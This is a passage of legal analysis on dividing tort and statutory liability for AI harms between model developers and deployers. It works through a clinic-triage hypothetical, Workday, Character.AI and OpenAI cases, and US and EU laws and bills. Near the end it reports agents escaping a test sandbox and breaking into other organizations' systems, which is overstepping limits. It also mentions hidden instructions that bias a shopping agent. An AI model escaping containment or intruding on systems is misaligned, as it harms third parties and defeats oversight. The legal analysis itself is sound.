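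The controlling employer must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, but OSHA doesn't expect it to inspect as often or know as much about the trade as the firm that employs the workers. It should look more closely at a contractor with a poor safety record. In 2018 a federal appeals court confirmed that OSHA could cite a general contractor for a danger that only a subcontractor's workers faced.

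OSHA's policy fits an AI supply chain better than the joint-employer tests do, because it can give several firms different duties over the same hazard without deciding whose "worker" the model is. But OSHA issues citations and fines and does not compensate injured people. Its policy also assumes a shared worksite that the controlling employer can inspect in person, whereas an AI developer may have thousands of customers and see only the text that passes through its servers. Applying this approach to AI would require a law or court ruling that turns these roles into duties owed to people like the patient.

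### Sorting a developer's levers

*Agents Aren't Agents* points out that trainers, hosts, application builders and users all steer the same model. The developer exerts some of its influence before the clinic signs up. The rest depends on powers that the developer keeps, each of which it can either hold in reserve or exercise.

| Lever | Reserved control | Exercised control |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The terms require human review of medical advice, but the developer never checks | The developer makes the clinic demonstrate its review process before granting access |
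| Filters | The developer may add a filter for medical questions but has not done so | A filter checks each answer before the patient sees it |
| Monitoring | The contract allows the developer to inspect usage | Software scans the clinic's traffic and the developer's staff follow up on alerts |
| Updates | The developer may change the model at any time | The developer replaces the model that the clinic tested |
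| Cutting off access | The developer may close an account that breaks its rules | The developer suspends the clinic |

If the Board's 2020 rule were applied by analogy, a filter that checks every answer would have the continuous effect that the rule requires. So would an update, since it changes all the answers that follow. An unenforced usage policy would look more like the basic ground rules of a contract, which the rule does not count even as indirect control. Cutting off a customer would also be weak evidence of control, because under the rule a firm does not control dismissals merely by refusing to let another firm's employee keep working on its contract.

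Under *Browning-Ferris*, the unused rights would matter more, and a developer with broad terms of service could look like a partner in every customer's business. The D.C. Circuit's distinction helps sort these rights. A court should give more weight to a right to block unsafe medical answers, even if the developer has never used it, than to a right to close accounts for nonpayment, because only the first concerns how the model treats patients.

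### Does the law reward a developer for looking away?

Business groups have long objected that if control brings liability, firms will exercise less of it. Suppose two developers sell similar models to clinics. One scans medical conversations for signs of danger and warns the clinics, while the other reserves the right to do so but never does. If only exercised control counts, the second developer is safer from lawsuits, but its customers' patients are worse off. The California rule on hirers who retain control raises a similar worry, because it is hard to argue that a hirer who never intervenes contributed to an accident.

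Counting reserved control reduces this advantage, but a developer could respond by deleting the right of control from its contract. It could usually still filter, monitor or withdraw the model as long as the model runs on its servers. A better rule would be based on what the developer could reasonably do, regardless of its contract. OSHA's approach to controlling employers comes close, because a general contractor with authority over a site cannot avoid its duty by staying away.

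The Labor Department's proposed test would instead disregard certain contract terms on safety and legal compliance, along with quality standards and the use of a franchise model. A franchisor could then require safety training without making itself look like an employer. A similar exemption for AI would let developers supervise customers without fear that doing so would count against them. It would resolve only half of the objection, though, because it would not give the second developer any reason to start looking.

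A duty based on capacity would give it a reason, but such a duty has problems. US negligence law does not usually make people liable just because they could have stopped someone else's wrong. The developer is more involved than a bystander because its model writes the answers, but that argument is weaker when only the clinic was careless. The duty would also have to be modest. A court might expect automated checks for serious dangers and closer attention to customers with a record of trouble, but nobody could expect a developer to read every message.

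Developers could also escape a capacity-based duty by publishing their weights, which gives up most of their later control. Few seem likely to do this for legal reasons alone, because they would be giving away the product they sell. But the legal benefit might sway an undecided developer, and lawmakers would then need to attach some duties to the decision to release.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, filed the most important American case on this kind of shared responsibility. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a business software company. He says all of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

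US laws against job discrimination apply to an employer and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its tools disproportionately excluded protected groups, which is known as disparate impact. She wrote that, on Mobley's account, the software took part in the hiring decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

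The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker does not become an employer's agent when the employer uses it to remove every applicant over forty. In May 2025 she applied the same distinction when she provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. The group includes people whom Workday's own AI features assessed, but not people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, 2026).

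In June, Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) that the judge had refused another request to dismiss claims against Workday. The applicants now want to bring race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027.

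Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that most people in the age group have no evidence that its AI ever assessed them. Workday also says that the applicants' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate or that Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

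In a 2026 ruling relevant to the incentive to avoid checking for harm, the court refused the applicants' request that Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom reports that the data is held in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. These restrictions protect applicants' privacy, but they presumably make it harder for Workday to check how its tools treat people across all its customers.

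### When a vendor becomes an agent

In *Mobley*, the customer's control over the vendor helps make the vendor responsible, because an agent is someone who acts for another and under that person's control. This reverses the usual approach, seen in *Browning-Ferris*, where the customer was responsible because it controlled the workers.

An employer cannot see how Workday's model scores people, let alone direct it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that this does not rule out agency, which requires only a right of control, and that the employer keeps that right even if it rarely uses it. The employer can override a rejection, reconfigure or disable a feature, audit the results, or end the contract. But it has handed over the moment-to-moment screening, which Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

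The answer is persuasive for some of these powers. A recruiter who can reverse an individual rejection has real authority over the vendor's work. But every customer can end a contract, and if that were enough, almost any supplier that worked on a customer's behalf might be an agent. Chang's argument is helped by the fact that agency requires less control than employment, but it should rest on the power to override and reconfigure.

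Chang's test for which vendors are agents looks at how much of the decision they make:

- A vendor that only supplies a database of candidates is not an agent.
- A vendor whose software rejects people before any human sees their application is one.
- If the software only makes recommendations, the answer depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them.

In Chang's view, a developer that publishes a model's weights is not the agent of an employer that downloads and runs the model, because the employer has not delegated anything to the developer.

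Chang also argues that the theory still holds after two recent federal changes. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and in January 2025 the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI hiring. Chang seems right that neither change affects the words "any agent", which courts read in their ordinary common-law sense. Chang is less convincing in claiming that Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers reached the same view independently. California's 2025 rules do define an agent as someone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer", including through automated systems. But the regulators finished those rules after Judge Lin's ruling, and Mobley's lawyers were making their arguments to her.

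*Mobley* is of only limited help to the clinic's patient. The case depends on employment statutes, and Workday sells a finished screening product, so it is closer to an intermediate firm than to the developer of a general-purpose model. The reasoning would apply best to a company that sells clinics a complete triage service and decides which patients to send to hospital. It would apply less well to a developer that only supplies the underlying model, because the clinic may not have delegated anything to that developer directly.

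Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks agency law overlooks the developers that design and market AI agents. She calls them "shadow principals" in a forthcoming article, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes. These developers have a lasting but hidden influence over what an agent does for its user, but they fit none of agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and third parties. Lee would adapt duties such as loyalty, which requires an agent to put its principal's interests first, to account for the developer's influence.

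The Regulatory Review describes a developer that uses hidden instructions to make a shopping agent favor stores that share revenue with the developer. A joint-employer lawyer might call this exercised control, since the instructions affect every purchase, but the shopper cannot see it. A duty of loyalty would suit that case well. It would protect the patient with chest pain less, because a developer with no conflict of interest can still ignore its own test results.

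## Duties a developer cannot pass down to deployers

A developer that ignored a flaw in its model will probably say that the clinic that deployed it chose the medical use, wrote the instructions and had the last chance to catch the error. In 1964, a court rejected a similar argument that Ford made about one of its dealers.

### Ford and its dealer

In October 1958, Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford from an authorized dealer, Maywood Bell. About six weeks later, the car pulled to the right on a freeway and hit a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. Their expert thought a piston in the brake system had failed to retract, causing the brakes to engage on their own. The crash had damaged the car too badly for anyone to check whether the part was defective from the start.

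In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (Traynor, 1964), Ford argued that nobody had shown the defect was there when the car left its hands. The car had passed through two other dealers, and Maywood Bell, the dealer that sold it, had removed the power steering unit before the sale. Traynor, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of California, rejected the argument. Ford relied on its dealers for the final inspections and adjustments needed to make its cars ready to drive. Traynor held that Ford "cannot delegate its duty" to have cars reach buyers free from dangerous defects, so it could not escape liability by blaming something a dealer did or failed to do.

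The dealer was strictly liable too, although a jury had cleared it of negligence and its contract promised only to replace defective parts. Traynor reasoned that the dealer may be the only firm the buyer can reach and may be able to pressure the manufacturer. The two firms can settle the cost between themselves. According to the law firm Severson, a California appeal court later applied the same rule to Yamaha's US distributor after a dealer installed a motorcycle's throttle incorrectly.

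A developer that sells a finished triage assistant under its own name, and leaves the final setup to a reseller, is in Ford's position. If the reseller forgets to switch on emergency referrals, the developer cannot avoid liability by blaming the reseller. The comparison is weaker for a developer that sells general access to a model, because it did not undertake to deliver a triage assistant. The firm that builds the assistant looks more like Ford, and under *Vandermark* the maker of a finished product is liable even if the defect came from a component. The model developer's liability would then depend on the rules for upstream suppliers.

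### Defenses for upstream suppliers

Under the component-parts rule, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration created the defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out this test and cited a case in which designing car seats jointly with Saturn did not count as substantial participation. Some cooperation is normal because most components have to fit into a larger product.

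The sophisticated-user rule excuses a manufacturer from warning trained users about a danger that people with their training should already know. A related rule protects a supplier that reasonably relies on an expert buyer to warn others. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the Supreme Court of California said that this second rule applies only if the buyer knows, or has reason to know, of the specific danger. The buyer in that case knew that asbestos was harmful, but the evidence did not establish that it knew how much more dangerous the supplier's type was.

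The learned-intermediary rule comes mainly from prescription drug cases. A drug company ordinarily meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides whether the drug suits the patient.

The substantial modification defense protects a manufacturer when someone else's later change made the product dangerous. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the resulting injury. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where someone had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people not to make such a change.

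| Defense | General-purpose model through an API | Fine-tuned model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component parts | Fails if the model itself plays down chest pain; may succeed if only the clinic's instructions made it unsafe | Weaker if the developer's staff did the fine-tuning for this clinic | Often strong if the model is sound, since the developer usually takes no part in integration |
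| Sophisticated user | Works if the clinic knew of this flaw, but not if it only knew that chatbots make mistakes | Weak if the customer had no reason to know that fine-tuning can damage safeguards | Weak, because anyone can download the model |
| Learned intermediary | Plausible only if a clinician reads the answer before the patient acts on it | The same, if the warning is still accurate for the altered model | Difficult, because the developer does not know which clinicians to warn |
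| Substantial modification | Weak against ordinary system prompts, which the developer invites customers to write | Depends on whether the change caused the harm and whether the developer should have expected it | Strongest when someone deliberately trains the safeguards away |

The learned-intermediary rule helps the developer least when a clinic is highly automated. If the assistant answers patients at night and no clinician sees the exchange, no one applies the warning to the individual patient, which is the doctor's job under the rule.

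Modification is harder to judge. Deliberately training a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests resembles cutting the hole in the safety gate. Fine-tuning on harmless data that happens to weaken those refusals is different, because the customer was using the model as the developer intended and did not mean to weaken them. Researchers have published evidence of this effect, so a developer that sells fine-tuning without mentioning it would have trouble defending a failure-to-warn claim after *Liriano*.

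Releasing the weights can also protect a developer in practice, even when it has no legal defense. Ramakrishnan points out that the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used a particular downloaded model, whereas an API can keep a record of its use.

### *Garcia* and Google's alleged role

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and other roles. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14 and died by suicide less than a year later, in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which built the model and ran the app, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so she made no findings of fact.

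US courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, so Conway separated the design of the app from what the chatbots said. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, missing reporting tools and chatbots programmed with human mannerisms. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because a developer's training choices largely take effect through the words the model produces. The patient with chest pain would have a stronger claim over a missing referral safeguard than over the wording of the message.

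Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. She alleged that the underlying model began at Google, where Character Technologies' founders used to work, and that Google later provided the cloud computing and specialized chips the app needed. Conway said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that was enough for the claim to continue. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025) quotes Google's reply that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

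The point about public technology protects a developer that publishes research. It less clearly protects one that publishes weights, since a firm that downloads them is using the developer's own model, not an imitation. Conway also treated the cloud services as support for the claim that Google substantially participated in the integration. That part of the ruling is hard to accept, because every large model needs chips, and supplying them is weak evidence of who designed the feature that failed. If supplying computing power were enough, the big cloud companies could be liable for much of the industry's output.

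Conway also let a claim for aiding and abetting proceed, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A cloud company that offers every customer the same service and knows nothing of a particular flaw would be much harder to hold liable for aiding and abetting.

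Her ruling on negligence matters more for ordinary developers. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for treating control of an app as custody of its user. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others and can control that risk can owe a duty of care. Garcia's allegations about the app's release met that test. A developer may therefore owe the clinic's patient a duty of its own, even though only the clinic has accepted the patient into its care.

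Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, as Ramakrishnan notes. No jury decided what Google had contributed.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, California judge Murphy ordered courts to handle a group of suits against OpenAI together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group includes twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

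The rulings that followed in April did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had wanted the federal court to defer to a similar state case. According to Courthouse News, both cases include strict liability and negligent design claims.

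A woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her won a more practical order that month, which kept his account blocked. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI also had to give her lawyers his chat logs. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Moghaddas, 2026) combines negligence and strict product liability with negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. Negligent entrustment doesn't require the product to be defective, so it suits cases in which the developer's mistake was to give a particular person access.

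OpenAI disputes the product theory in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing in part that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on October 14, 2026.

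The courts in these cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they will probably give less guidance on how to divide liability. OpenAI both trained the model and ran ChatGPT, so it cannot blame a separate deployer such as the clinic.

### Negligence or product liability

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025, and a California trial judge who refused to treat social media platforms as products in 2023 but let negligence claims proceed. He would accept product liability for AI models as a supplement to negligence, which he thinks has to be the foundation.

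His best argument is about the scope of product liability, which applies to a firm that sells or distributes a product. It would not apply to a developer that lets a thief steal a model's weights, gives a dangerous model to an untrustworthy outside tester, or runs a faulty model only inside its own business. It almost certainly would not apply to publishing weights without a commercial motive either. Courts could broaden the definition to cover these cases, but because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on a downloaded model might then be strictly liable for the developer's flaw.

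Ramakrishnan also worries about what juries would focus on. Under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors weigh a design's benefits against its risks and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. If the developer skipped a test, or its staff ignored a warning about a dangerous user, there may be no alternative design to discuss. Under the negligence instruction, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Injured people can often bring both claims, but he fears that the design question would distort the whole trial. That seems possible, though he offers no evidence from juries.

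Catherine Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan calls probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, argues that a plaintiff can use the developer's choices about data and testing to support a product claim. Product liability's larger advantage for plaintiffs is that they may not have to prove carelessness. Traynor explained why in a 1944 opinion about an exploding soda bottle, writing that an injured person can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process. In *Vandermark*, the buyer could still recover from a dealer that a jury had found not negligent. Product liability also prevents a seller from using its contract to avoid paying for injuries. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

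Strict product liability is often less strict than it sounds, because weighing a design's risks against its benefits is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. The patient could well lose under this risk-benefit test if the developer and the clinic were both careful and no safer design was feasible. The patient would have a better chance under a test based on what consumers expect.

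Ramakrishnan's alternative is his malfunction rule, which keeps negligence but lets a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone. He suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violated a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by society.
- It acted against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions a careful developer would have had.

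In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. The proposal extends the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs need this help partly because expert witnesses will be scarce. Many people who understand these models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access.

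Telling a patient with textbook symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning probably violates a clear expectation of safety, though it might not if the symptoms were unusual. Assigning fault is harder, because the patient receives the same message whether the developer ignored a flaw or the clinic deleted the referral instruction. If the clinic deleted the instruction, it would be unfair to infer that the developer alone was at fault.

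In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California let him rely on *res ipsa loquitur* against the doctors and nurses together, which left them to explain what had happened. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have to produce its test results and the clinic its old system prompts. That seems a sensible addition to Ramakrishnan's rule, although it would cost both firms some money even when neither was careless.

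For the clinic's patient, the choice between negligence and product liability matters less than the academic debate suggests. The developer sold access commercially, so Ramakrishnan's point about scope does not rule out a product claim, and the patient should plead both. The choice matters much more if the developer has not sold anything.

### When there is no separate deployer

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and broke into another company's online database. The incident involved no customer or sale, and there was no deployer to share the blame. On Ramakrishnan's reading, product liability does not apply. The non-delegable duties owed to patients and pupils do not apply either, because OpenAI had not taken the other company into its care.

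The remaining claim is negligence, but a company whose database someone has copied may have suffered only financial loss, which negligence law seldom covers. Ramakrishnan notes that existing tort law does not always cover conduct that might violate the federal computer crime statute. He wants courts to fill this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents do not do anything that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. His malfunction rule would then help with proof, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers has plainly malfunctioned.

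This would be a substantial change for judges to make on their own, but the case for it is stronger here than when a customer has altered the model. The developer chose the test, built the environment meant to contain the agent, and was the only firm able to stop it. Some US senators want legislation instead. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

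### What only the developer can do

**Training choices.** A clinic that deploys an assistant has no say in which answers the developer rewarded during training. If the developer rewarded reassuring answers and the model now reassures people with chest pain, the clinic can tell it to be cautious, but that instruction may not reliably undo the training. A contract can make the clinic responsible for its own instructions, but it cannot give the clinic control over training that finished before the clinic became a customer.

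**Testing before release.** The clinic can and should test its own assistant, but only the developer can withhold a model from every customer at once. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for AI, points out that a person suing over missing tests must show that better testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model reached its answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court said that if conduct is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. This inference would matter most against a developer that never tested its model on medical questions, because a developer whose tests had revealed the flaw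 could hardly argue that testing would have made no difference.

**Security of the weights.** An API customer never holds the weights, so it cannot protect them. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognized that a laboratory holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The same reasoning would apply to a model that could help a thief kill many people, though few models are that dangerous. An intermediate firm that receives the weights takes on the same duty for its own copy. A developer that publishes the weights has nothing left to secure, so any negligence claim would have to concern the decision to publish.

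**Warning of known flaws.** If a developer's tests show that its model understates the seriousness of chest pain, the developer needs to tell the clinic using the model about that specific flaw. A line in the terms of service saying that AI can make mistakes would not be enough under the reasoning in *Webb*, because it does not identify the specific danger. A developer that offers its model through an API knows which deployers to warn, and can warn them again when it finds a new flaw or changes the model. But if it has released the weights, it may only be able to publish a notice, which some deployers may never see.

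A specific warning would shift much of the blame to a clinic that ignored it and let the assistant answer such patients alone. But a developer that could have fixed the flaw cheaply might still have to pay the patient, because American courts generally do not let a manufacturer merely warn about a danger it could reasonably have designed out.

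## How enacted and proposed laws divide the duties

Most of these duties come from judges, but legislators have written several laws and bills for AI, and the European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software. Some of these measures give an injured person no new grounds to sue, and few specify how a developer and a deployer should share a loss.

The table compares five enacted and proposed laws. In early December 2026, California's law was the only one that courts could fully apply. The EU directive was days from taking effect and Colorado's law was weeks away. The EU had postponed Article 25 of its AI Act, and the AI LEAD Act was only a bill in the US Senate.

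| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California AB 316 | AI LEAD Act (bill) | EU AI Act, Article 25 | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can be sued?** | Both firms, for discrimination | Anyone existing law allows | The developer; the deployer in limited cases | Nobody for damages, but regulators can fine | Makers of products and components, some importers and sellers |
| **On what standard?** | Existing discrimination law | Existing law | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability | Compliance with safety rules | A defect, without proof of carelessness |
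| **Can one firm blame the other?** | Yes | Yes, but it cannot blame the AI's autonomy | The deployer often can, the developer less so | Duties pass to a deployer that changes the system enough | Not to avoid paying the victim |
| **Can a contract shift the duty?** | Not for a firm's own discrimination | Not addressed | Not by unreasonably limiting liability | Only in part | Not against the victim |
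| **Who must inform whom?** | Developer tells deployer; deployer tells consumer | Not addressed | Developer must warn of foreseeable risks | Suppliers inform whoever is responsible for the system | Firms must disclose evidence if a court orders it |
| **Effect** | Splits responsibility by fault | Bars an excuse | Developer pays first, deployer is a backup | Moves safety duties | Close to a non-delegable duty |

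### Colorado's split by fault

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about over-regulation. The new law drops many of the old procedural duties, including impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to National Law Review. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

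Section 6-1-1707 divides liability only in suits for unlawful discrimination. The suit must involve a decision about something like a job, a home, a loan or health care, and an automated tool must have materially influenced that decision. The court then allocates fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation".

The section would not apply to the patient in variant (c), who is suing over careless triage. It might apply if the patient was a woman and the developer's tests had shown that the model played down chest pain mainly in women. If she could prove unlawful discrimination, the developer could reduce its share by pointing to the deleted instruction, and the clinic could reduce its own by pointing to the ignored tests. The section is headed "no joint and several liability", but its text provides only that it creates none beyond what existing law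 permits.

The law voids any contract clause that would make one firm cover damages for the other's own discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended, marketed or contracted for. The developer can use this exception only if it gave the customer the information the law requires, so developers have a commercial reason to disclose it.

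That information includes the tool's known limitations and risks, when a deployer should not use it, and any update likely to change its results materially. A bank that scores loan applicants would be entitled to all of this. The clinic probably would not be, because the disclosure rules exempt most health-care providers and their suppliers, except in employment decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, and a firm will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

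The developer of a foundation model may fall outside the act, because a company that makes a component is not a "developer" if someone builds the component into a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge. Like the labor-law tests that count only exercised control, this definition gives a developer an incentive not to find out what its customers are building.

### California removes an excuse

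AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. In variant (c), the developer can therefore argue that the clinic deleted the instruction, but not that the model acted on its own. The statute does not help the patient in variant (d), because removing this defense does not make a careful firm negligent.

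Srinivasan criticizes AB 316 for assuming a single AI system. One company's agent may now hand part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, and she objects that the law does not specify which of the three companies loses the defense. This objection is not very strong, because the statute's wording seems to deny the defense to all of them. Her better point is that if nobody records what passes between the agents, a court cannot tell whose agent went wrong or divide the fault. She proposes mandatory logs of each handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and a clear rule for sharing liability. Such a rule could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

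Jurors can still blame the AI when a defendant is not allowed to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American participants short accounts of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam and a loss of data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36 percent assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the participants to divide it again.

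In 27 to 73 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The participants were not a real jury and did not deliberate. The study also did not separate developers from deployers, so it cannot show how jurors would split fault between them. But it suggests that the patient with chest pain might get part of the blame for trusting the assistant instead of calling an ambulance.

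### The AI LEAD Act puts the developer first

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would let a person harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care". Unlike most negligence claims, claims under the bill would cover financial loss and emotional distress.

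A deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer is in the case and solvent. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been.

This gives the deployer a kind of non-delegable duty that applies only when the patient needs it. It would protect the patient of a clinic that bought its assistant from a start-up that has since failed. The bill lets the clinic seek reimbursement from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

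The bill handles variant (c) less well. The developer ignored a known flaw, so it is liable. The clinic was careless, but it probably did not make a "substantial modification", because the bill limits that term to changes the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. A developer that sells API access expects its customers to rewrite their instructions. Unless deleting the line counts as intentional misuse, the court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case, and the developer could owe the full $1 million.

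The patient could try suing the clinic for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. The clinic would presumably argue that the suit conflicts with its right to dismissal.

If the clinic did count as liable, the court would have to apply a badly drafted clause on joint fault. The clause allows each firm to be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is contradictory, because a firm that is jointly and severally liable can owe more than its own portion. A judge would have to choose between applying joint and several liability and limiting each firm to the harm it caused.

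Supporters of the bill mostly argue from fairness and incentives. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Senator Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks why AI should be different. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would encourage companies to prioritize safety over a fast release. The Center for Humane Technology argues in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that consumers have no clear path to accountability. That overstates the problem, since negligence claims are already moving through the courts, but a federal statute would settle whether software is a product.

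Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Developers also have more specific grounds for complaint. The bill excuses a claimant from proving that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", but it does not define that phrase. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the law would apply to any suit begun after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

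The bill's basic structure is less radical than these complaints suggest. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that it draws partly on a model product liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes business-friendly state laws.

### Bills about rogue agents, and a White House that prefers lawsuits

After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, members of Congress began considering harm that agents cause on their own. Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts alone. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

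Two proposals from autumn 2026 use different standards. One, a bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill also covers the operators of agents and includes criminal liability.

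Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the second as a discussion draft on October 7. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to the Targeted News Service copy of her announcement. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

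Trahan's draft would close a gap that the Hawley–Murphy bill leaves open. If an agent breaks into a stranger's database despite its developer's care, the stranger could recover under a strict rule but not under one that only requires the developer to set reasonable limits. Strict liability is harder to justify when a deployer has changed the agent's instructions. If the clinic told an agent to cut referrals and the agent then turned away heart attack patients, a careful developer could be liable for harm caused by a goal the clinic set. A fair version of the draft would need a way to hold the clinic liable too. It would also need to specify whether a triage assistant that only gives advice counts as an agent.

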